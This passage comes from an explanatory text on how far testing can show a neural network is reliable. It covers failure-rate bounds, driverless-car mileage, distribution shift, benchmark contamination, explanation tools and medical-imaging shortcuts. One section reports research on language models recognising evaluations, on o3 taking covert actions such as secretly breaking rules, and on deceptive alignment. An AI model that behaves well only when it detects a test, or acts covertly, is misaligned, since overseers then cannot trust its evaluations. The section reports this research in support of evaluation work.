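Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by whether they help find many kinds of fault. Most studies have used only adversarial examples, but developers also make mistakes in model code and training settings. Mutation testing deliberately introduces such mistakes and counts how many of the faulty networks a test set can distinguish from the original. In one trial with 101 faulty networks, ordinary test images detected 44. Images with small adversarial changes that left the original network's answers unchanged detected 46, although Yuan and colleagues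 had assumed that these images were the weaker tests. Mutation testing checks a test set more directly than counting active neurons does, but its value depends on how closely the deliberate mistakes resemble real ones.

### Choosing tests for language models

Neuron coverage has had little influence on language model testing. Guo and colleagues describe coverage methods for GPT-style models as largely unexplored. Recording the internal values of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, since there can be billions of them. A language model also produces a new set of neuron outputs for each fragment of text it processes, so a few long documents might activate many neurons without testing much that users care about.

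Developers mostly rely on benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. Guo and colleagues suggest that coverage researchers should pay more attention to inputs and outputs, for example by measuring how many grammatical forms a set of test sentences includes. Cody and colleagues' method could serve a similar purpose, and customers could use it without access to the weights.

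Suppose a company wants to test a customer service chatbot in four languages, on five topics, with short, medium and long messages. There are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. If the company only tries every pair of features, such as "Spanish" with "refunds" or "refunds" with "long", it has 20 + 12 + 15 = 47 pairs to cover. Each message covers three pairs, and 20 well-chosen messages can cover all 47. The company can explain to a manager or regulator what the tests included, which it couldn't do with a list of active neurons. But the coverage score depends on which features the company listed. If the list leaves out the user's age, the tests can reach 100% coverage without including any messages written by children.

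## How much a passed test proves

If a customer service chatbot answers all of a company's test messages correctly, the company still doesn't know how often it will fail with real customers. As Sifakis (2023) explains in *Testing System Intelligence*, a single failure can disprove the claim that a system handles every input correctly, but passing tests can prove it only if they cover every possible input. Testers can try every input to a small circuit with no memory, but not every message to a chatbot, so they usually settle for a statistical claim about how often the system fails.

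### The bound from a run of passes

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of the inputs it receives in use, and testers draw n inputs independently and at random from the same source. The system passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long run of passes is very unlikely. By convention, testers who want 95% confidence rule out any value of p that would give such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

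p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the exact bound is 0.299%, or about 3 failures in every 1,000 uses.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
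| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion |

The true rate may be far below the bound. A single failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that if the rate were above the bound, a test run this clean would happen at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on how likely the rate was to be below the bound before the tests.

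The calculation doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so it applies equally well to a payroll program and a neural network. But when failures have to be rare, it can require a very large number of tests.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the bound to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its developers would need

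n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, developers would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance. The fleet of 100 would need more than 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

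The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 2,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in less than eight months, but driving that many cars on public roads already exposes people to the risk the developer is trying to measure. Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to support that rate with the zero-failure bound. That is roughly 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

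Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. The expected wait for the first failure would be over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

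Butler and Finelli noted that testers could check a system much faster if it rarely receives inputs in use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect a system that only just met the same target to fail for the first time after 16 days of testing. This does not help with a flight control system, which gets about ten inputs a second. It might help with a network that reads a few scans a day, since a computer can run thousands of scans in an hour. But somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct, and radiologists can't label millions of scans.

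Another approach is to repair the system after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found diminishing returns from this approach in a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular worry with neural networks, because retraining to correct one error can change many weights and so affect other answers.

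Engineers might also run several imperfect versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can establish this independence by testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the versions for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure, even though joint failures would be about a thousand times more common than if the versions failed independently.

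Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers have even less reason to assume that networks trained on similar data fail independently.

These arguments do not set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the common view that they had set one at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. By then, cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the oracle matter more as tests get longer. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle accepts every wrong answer, no number of passes will remove that doubt.

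### How prior evidence reduces the testing needed

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence someone with no prior knowledge of a system could draw from a run without failures. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 such hours, there is a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. An observer who wants much more confidence than this needs other evidence.

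Zhao and colleagues show how to use such evidence without claiming to know more than one does. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. It then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a required limit p is at least

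θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, all of the assessor's doubt is concentrated on rates just above p, which clean miles are slowest to rule out.

Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the required limit is the human death rate. An assessor who begins 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it meets the limit. An assessor who begins 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

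The 90% needs a justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the justification could come from a simple safety system that stops the car without using machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. Evidence about how a network works internally or how it was developed could also help justify the figure, but someone would have to turn that evidence into a defensible number.

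A developer's track record usually gives weaker support than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all n earlier products, an observer with no other information should put the probability of it succeeding again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has about an 8% chance of failing to meet its target. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive expert analyses supporting claims of extremely improbable accidents often turn out to be mistaken.

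Prior confidence also helps much less once failures occur. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a single death raised the distance required by the conservative method to 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 243 million under the classical method. The conservative method requires more miles because it allows for the possibility that the death was not just bad luck.

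### A hypothetical result from Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, a pilot approved by Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

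Suppose the physicians find no serious error in the first 500 cases. The bound would be 3.0% after 100 patients, or about one serious error in 34 patients, and 0.60% after 500, or one in 167. If the AI went on to treat 10,000 patients, the result would be compatible with anywhere from zero to 60 serious errors.

An AI that made a serious error with one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of getting through all 500 cases without making one. The weekly sample might not reveal the problem quickly either. A physician who checked 20 prescriptions a week, again a hypothetical number, would have about a 2% chance of catching such an error in any given week.

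Whether a bound of 0.60% is acceptable depends on how much harm an error could do. It would be alarming for an AI that prescribed chemotherapy, but here the short list of skin treatments limits the harm. That list may protect patients more than another few hundred reviews would.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises from 0.60% to about 0.75%. A reviewer who sees only the information the AI received may miss an error that depends on something the patient left out, such as a pregnancy. Case review also doesn't show whether patients do better with the AI than with a doctor, which a clinical trial would test.

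What a test proves also depends on how reviewers record the errors they do find. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this for software that decides whether a driverless car needs to intervene. A log with four failures in 50,000 decisions could describe four unnecessary interventions or four missed dangers. They found that a log that doesn't distinguish between the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to interpret it cautiously. Some failures are also hard to identify. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, someone has to work out whether it would have crashed without braking.

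### Distribution shift

The zero-failure bound applies to inputs like those in the tests. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those the network receives in use. It can be large even when no individual input is unusual.

Suppose testers try a driving network on 1,000 scenes, 950 in daylight and 50 at night. The network passes them all, so the overall bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. But suppose it never fails by day and fails on 4% of night scenes. It would still have a 13% chance of passing all 50 night tests. Its failure rate on the test mixture is 0.2%, which is within the bound. If half the scenes it meets in use are at night, it will fail on 2% of scenes, ten times as often.

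Testers can correct for this kind of shift if they know how common each kind of input is in use:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of each kind in use × failure rate on that kind)

Testers who want to know how often a network fails in each kind of scene need a separate bound for each kind. If the network passes all fifty of its night tests, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in at most 5.8% of night scenes, however many daylight scenes it has passed.

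The correction is impossible for kinds of input that the tests did not include. For instance, reweighting upright images would not have predicted how badly Cody and colleagues' digit reader did on rotated ones. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the computer scientist John Fox, who says that formal proofs, hazard analysis and testing all have the weakness of relying on designers to predict the circumstances in which people will use the system.

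Comparisons with people can have the same problem. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, warns against comparing driverless cars in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. It also points out that an average can hide concentrated risks. A car that is safer overall but more dangerous to pedestrians near schools may still be unacceptable.

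### Related tests and changing systems

If test results depend on one another, n tests give less information than the formula assumes. Suppose a company writes 1,000 test questions for a chatbot by changing the names and dates in 20 templates. If the chatbot always passes all 50 versions of a template or fails all 50, the company has effectively run 20 tests, and the bound is 14% rather than 0.3%.

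Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that enters difficult conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. A program can also damage its own stored data when it fails, which makes another failure more likely. Similarly, a language model may build on a mistake because its earlier answers become part of its input as a conversation continues.

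Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. They found that an assessor with too little initial confidence in a system should not begin operational testing, because a long run without failures will eventually reduce that confidence. In some cases, a run with a few failures gives more confidence than one with none. This is because tests that strongly depend on each other can produce long runs without failures even when the system is unreliable, while a few isolated failures are evidence that the tests are not all repeating the same result.

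The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. If Nolla Health replaced its model after the 300th patient in the hypothetical example above, only 200 of the 500 clean cases would come from the new model, and its bound would be 1.5%.

Evidence about the old version still has some value if there are good reasons to think the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before an update. If the assessor is certain that the update did not make the car less safe, no more miles are necessary. With 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death, and with 80% it needs about 170 million. A network's developers may find even 99% hard to justify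 after retraining, since they cannot read the change in the weights as they would read a change in code.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. This happens easily with language models, because developers train them on text from the internet, where people publish and discuss benchmarks. A network can then answer correctly from memory without being able to solve similar problems.

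Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in the training data. A model answers all 300 correctly, along with 70% of the other 700. It scores 79%, but would score about 70% on new questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured this effect on GSM8k, a popular benchmark. They had people write new problems of similar style and difficulty, then compared each model's accuracy on the two sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation is part of the explanation. But even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems.

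Developers can also weaken a test without training on it, by using it repeatedly to choose between versions. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set, so a pass seems to rule out a failure rate that high. But if a developer tries 20 such versions on independent sets of 300 tests, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A buyer who sees only the successful result will be far too confident in it. Fresh, private tests reduce both problems if the developer does not reuse them.

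### Models with equal scores but different behaviour

Even a clean test set that is representative of the training data may not show how a network will behave elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter in use.

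They introduce the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day whether β = 0.3 and D = 10 or β = 0.25 and D = 20. Data from the first weeks can't distinguish these two cases, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 48% in the second.

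To look for the same problem in neural networks, the researchers trained groups of models on the same data, with the same architecture and objective. They changed only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then gave the models stress tests, inputs from outside the ordinary test set chosen to check a particular kind of behaviour.

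In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers were about 76% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, their average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

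The researchers found similar patterns in medical imaging. Networks that detected eye disease equally well in images from familiar cameras varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Networks that classified skin conditions differed in how their accuracy varied across skin types. No one had chosen these differences, and ordinary test scores did not show them.

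The two vault networks have the same problem on a small scale. Repeating the four ordinary tests would not help anyone choose between them. Turning both keys halfway would help, but only if someone thought to try it and knew the correct answer. The experiment with pixelated photographs shows that retraining a network with the same recipe produces a new system that needs its own stress tests. The size of the differences in that experiment does not measure the risk in ordinary use, because heavily pixelated photographs may be rare in practice.

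### Models that recognise a test

Testing can also differ from use because language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds, from 61 datasets, and asked how likely each one was to come from a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an AUC of 0.83. This means that if one test transcript and one real one are picked at random, there is an 83% chance that the model gave the test transcript the higher probability. Guessing would give 50%, and a group of people reached 92%. Both models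 and people found tests easier to recognise when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when it showed an ordinary chat.

In that study, the researchers asked the models directly, but models also raise the subject unprompted. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's testing, states that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Counting such remarks can miss cases because a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so researchers also look for signs of recognition in the network's internal values.

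In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its users. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its written reasoning, covert actions became less common if the reasoning mentioned a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests, and the rate in ordinary use may be higher than 0.4%.

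More tests of the same kind do not solve the problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails on those, but fails 1% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate in testing is 0.1%, so it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, which would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate there is 1%. Running a million tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% failure rate in testing.

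By 2026, this problem was affecting what testers were willing to conclude. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports preliminary tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. Apollo found no severe misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo judged that, without substantial further experiments, the results would provide little evidence for or against the model's alignment.

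Barez and colleagues argue more generally that measures based on behaviour, including attempts to provoke failures, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. Evaluation awareness doesn't show that a model has such a goal, because the model may only have learned from its training data that people expect careful answers in tests. In either case, the tester's estimate of how the model behaves in use is wrong. Tests built from real conversations can reduce this error, as can monitoring after release, although monitoring finds failures only after they have reached users.

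### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have ways to estimate failure rates far below 3/n. These methods need more information from each test than whether it passed, or they need testers to deliberately choose unusual inputs. They also replace some of the missing tests with assumptions.

One established method, importance sampling, tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then corrects the failure rate to account for this. Testers give each failure a weight, which is the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the tests, then add up the weights and divide by the number of tests. Suppose thick fog affects one mile in 10,000, but testers put it in half of 1,000 simulated miles and observe 25 failures, all in fog. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, or 5 per million miles,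 which is one failure every 200,000 miles of ordinary driving on average.

A single failure can change the estimate a lot. One in clear weather would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 2,000 per million. The method also depends on how well the simulation matches real fog. Salako and Muhammad point out that methods for assessing rare failures typically need detailed data or validated simulations, which assessors may not have.

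Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling to estimate how often small language models produce particular rare outputs. These outputs occurred on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and the estimates used only about 65,000 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would usually find no examples in that many runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate method they tested, ahead of methods that extrapolated from the network's internal values, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton could check the estimates only because the models were small enough to run billions of times.

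Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimated this chance for each question in a modest sample, then used the highest values to predict the highest chance in a much larger set. They relied on a pattern in which the logarithm of the highest chance tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

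For example, suppose the highest chance of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁶ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in questions, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, although the original sample had produced none.

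In tests of how readily models would give dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but when the forecast is 1 in 10,000, the true value could still be 1 in 1,000. The method assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the sample. It cannot predict a failure that depends on a kind of question missing from the sample, or one that appears only when the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

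## Finding the cause of a failure and checking the explanation

When a test or a user finds a wrong output, developers need to know its cause before they can fix it. Software engineers call the wrong behaviour a failure and its cause a fault. In the library program, the failure is a fine for a reader who is one day late, and the fault is the missing three-day grace period. A programmer can change `days_late > 0` to `days_late > 3`, knowing that this affects only books that are one to three days late.

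A wrong output from a neural network also comes from exact arithmetic, but tracing it back leads to most of the weights at once. *The Future of Software Quality Assurance* (Goericke, 2020) notes that the cause could be the training data, the parameters, the network or the labelling, and that it is hard for a tester to tell which.

### Faults outside the code

If a neural network marks a healthy chest scan as suspicious, radiologists may have mislabelled similar scans in the training data, or the data may have included too few of them. The training objective may penalise missed tumours heavily and false alarms hardly at all. The architecture may also shrink each image until fine details disappear.

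In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) list faults they plan to plant in agents, which are programs trained by reward to choose actions. One agent collects treasure on a small grid, where a large treasure is worth 10 and a small one 1. Training multiplies each reward by a discount factor for every step needed to reach it. With a factor of 0.99, a large treasure five steps away is worth 10 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 9.5, and a small one next to the agent is worth 0.99. If a developer sets the factor to 0.3 by mistake, the large treasure is worth only 0.02 and the small one 0.3. The agent will then collect nearby small treasures, even though the code runs as written.

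Other faults on the list are outside the network. For example, a temperature sensor in a data centre might read 5°C too high. A city might also train a traffic light controller on quiet roads and then use it at rush hour, in which case the fault isn't a bug in the code.

Developers usually repair a network by changing its training data or objective and retraining it, which can cause errors on cases it used to get right. Suppose a network that reads medical scans makes 300 errors on 10,000 test scans, and the retrained version makes 270. Retraining may have corrected 120 errors and introduced 90 new ones. The new errors could include cancers that the old version detected, so developers need to compare the two versions scan by scan.

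Deleting bad data can have side effects too. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained.

### Tracing an output to the training data

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that most affected an output. The direct method is to remove an example, train the network again and see what changes, but doing this for millions of examples would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They calculate how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly more, and how that shift would change the error on a test case:

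influence = −(gradient of test error) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of training example's error)

H measures how quickly the gradient of the overall training error changes as the weights change. With one weight, H is a single number and H⁻¹ is 1/H.

For example, a model predicts the same delivery time, w days, for every parcel. Nine training records give 2 days, and a tenth gives 12 because of a typing error. Training minimises the average of (w − z)², where z is the recorded time, so w is the mean, 3. H is 2. For a test parcel that took 2 days, the error is (3 − 2)² = 1 and its gradient is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. The gradient for the mistaken record is 2 × (3 − 12) = −18, so its influence on the test error is −2 × ½ × (−18) = 18. Removing the mistaken record reduces its weight in the average by 0.1, so the estimated change in the test error is −0.1 × 18 = −1.8. Removing a correct record would change the test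 error by an estimated +0.2.

The method picks out the bad record but overestimates the benefit of removing it. The test error would actually fall only from 1 to 0. The estimate is too high because influence functions are accurate for small changes, and this change removes a tenth of the data.

Real networks cause further problems because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum and H often has no stable inverse. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers instead ask how the weights would change if they also had to stay close to their present values and keep most predictions the same. This replaces H with a matrix that always has an inverse.

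For a network with a billion weights, the matrix would also have 10¹⁸ entries. A common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and splits its matrix into two smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from 10¹² to 2 million. A refined version has made influence functions usable on language models with billions of weights. Other methods train many models on random subsets of the data, or compare the gradients of training and test examples using copies of the model saved during training.

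A different tool, OLMoTrace, searches trillions of fragments of training text for word-for-word matches with a model's output. A match can indicate that the model memorised a passage, but not how it combined several sources into a new answer. Influence functions can find documents that share no wording with the output. Barez and colleagues show an English-to-Chinese translation for which the influential examples included a text about a singer's career, written in alternating English and Chinese sentences, some of them badly translated.

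The memory and computation needed for attribution remain a serious obstacle for the largest models. Attribution scores also still vary between training runs, and their errors can build up during training. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect an example, but to show that the example caused the failure, developers would have to remove or correct it, retrain the network, and check that the failure disappears, perhaps on a smaller network first.

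### Explaining an output with gradients

A post-hoc explanation describes how a model reached an output, and is made afterwards for a model that was not built to be understood. Many such explanations score each part of the input by its importance. Gradient saliency uses ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the output S would change if part x of the input changed slightly. For an image, software can display the scores as a heat map.

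The first vault network shows what these scores mean. With key A turned and key B unturned, only the first hidden unit is active. The output's gradient is then 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02 for key A and 0.6 × (−1.6) = −0.96 for key B, so a small increase in key A's input raises the output and a small increase in key B's lowers it. With neither key turned, both hidden units are at zero and would stay there after a small change to either input, so both gradients are zero, even though fully turning either key would set off the alarm.

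Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. This gives key B a score of −0.96 × 0 = 0 when only key A is turned, even though the alarm depends on key B being unturned. On images with a black background, the same multiplication gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the heat map follows the shape of the object whatever the network has learned.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, needs only the network's outputs. To explain the reading of a chest scan, the software divides the image into patches and makes many copies with random patches hidden. It runs the network on each copy, then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

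probability of pneumonia ≈ c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

Here z is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. If a patch containing a metal marker has a coefficient of 0.4, showing the marker raises the probability by about 0.4 for scans similar to this one. The coefficient depends on the size of the patches and on what the software puts in place of a hidden one, and it can change if the software draws different random copies.

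SHAP is a family of methods based on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total fairly among the players who produced it together. For example, a loan applicant might score 0.62 when a typical applicant would score 0.50, and the bank wants to know how much of the 0.12 difference comes from income, years at the same address and debt. The bank starts with the typical values, substitutes the applicant's own values in every combination, and records the score for each one.

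| Applicant's own values used | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.70 |
| Years at address | 0.55 |
| Debt | 0.30 |
| Income and years | 0.75 |
| Income and debt | 0.60 |
| Years and debt | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.62 |

Each feature's effect depends on which values the bank has already substituted. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first but 0.30 if it comes straight after debt. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all six possible orders.

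| Order | Income | Years | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, years, debt | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Income, debt, years | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Years, income, debt | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Years, debt, income | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Debt, income, years | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Debt, years, income | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

The three averages add up to 0.12. According to the table of scores, reducing the debt to a typical level would raise the score by 0.13, from 0.62 to 0.75, so the applicant can't infer an increase of 0.16 from the averages. The Shapley values would also be different if the bank chose another starting point, such as the average successful applicant. With 30 features there would be more than a billion combinations, so SHAP methods usually estimate the values or use the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

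*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) points out that a prediction can have several correct explanations in terms of its inputs. For example, suppose a fire alarm sounds if it detects smoke or heat, and the room has both. Shapley values divide the credit equally between them, while a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set of inputs would report smoke alone or heat alone. Two tools can therefore disagree without either being faulty, so a tester needs to know what each one calculates.

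### Shortcuts in medical images

Developers often use these tools to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data for reasons irrelevant to the task. Shortcuts are dangerous because the held-back test data usually contain them too.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network on X-rays from both places and tested it on held-back X-rays from the same two. It ranked an X-ray showing pneumonia above one without it about 93% of the time (an AUC of 0.931). On X-rays from Indiana University, the AUC fell to 0.815.

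Knowing the hospital alone was enough to do well on the combined data. A rule that scored every Mount Sinai X-ray higher than every NIH one would have had an AUC of 0.861. Networks could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of these X-rays, and heat maps suggested that they used details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

The researchers then selected images so that pneumonia was equally common in both sources, and the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on its own test data. When they made pneumonia ten times more common in one source than in the other, the network did better on the held-back images but not on the Indiana images. This experiment is stronger evidence about the cause than the heat maps, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

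DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers had often taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the collections could reveal which patients had COVID-19. Networks trained on such data had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-back images and below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Heat maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images as well as the lungs. In *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022), a researcher at Oregon State University describes a COVID-19 network that used the letter "R", which only marks the right side of the image.

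DeGrave and colleagues also warn that data from a new hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. If every hospital uses portable machines for its sickest patients, a network that recognises portable machines will do well everywhere. A heat map could then lead a tester to suspect the shortcut when accuracy figures would not.

### Repairing a network through its explanations

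Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found and corrected a network's reliance on a shortcut. They had trained the network to detect disease in discs of sugar beet leaf, using images that record many wavelengths of light. Its 99% accuracy seemed too high for a difficult task, and heat maps showed that it relied partly on the gel under the leaves.

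The researchers marked the leaf tissue in each image and added a penalty to the training objective for large gradients outside it. Accuracy on the ordinary test images fell to 95%. To remove the shortcut, they then replaced the background with an average colour, and the measured benefit of the repair depended heavily on which average they used. With the average colour of the whole image, the original network's accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, while the repaired one scored 82%. With the average colour of the background, the original network scored 81% and the repaired one 87%.

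The tests with replaced backgrounds were essential because, once training penalises bad heat maps, a good heat map is no longer independent evidence that the network has stopped using the background.

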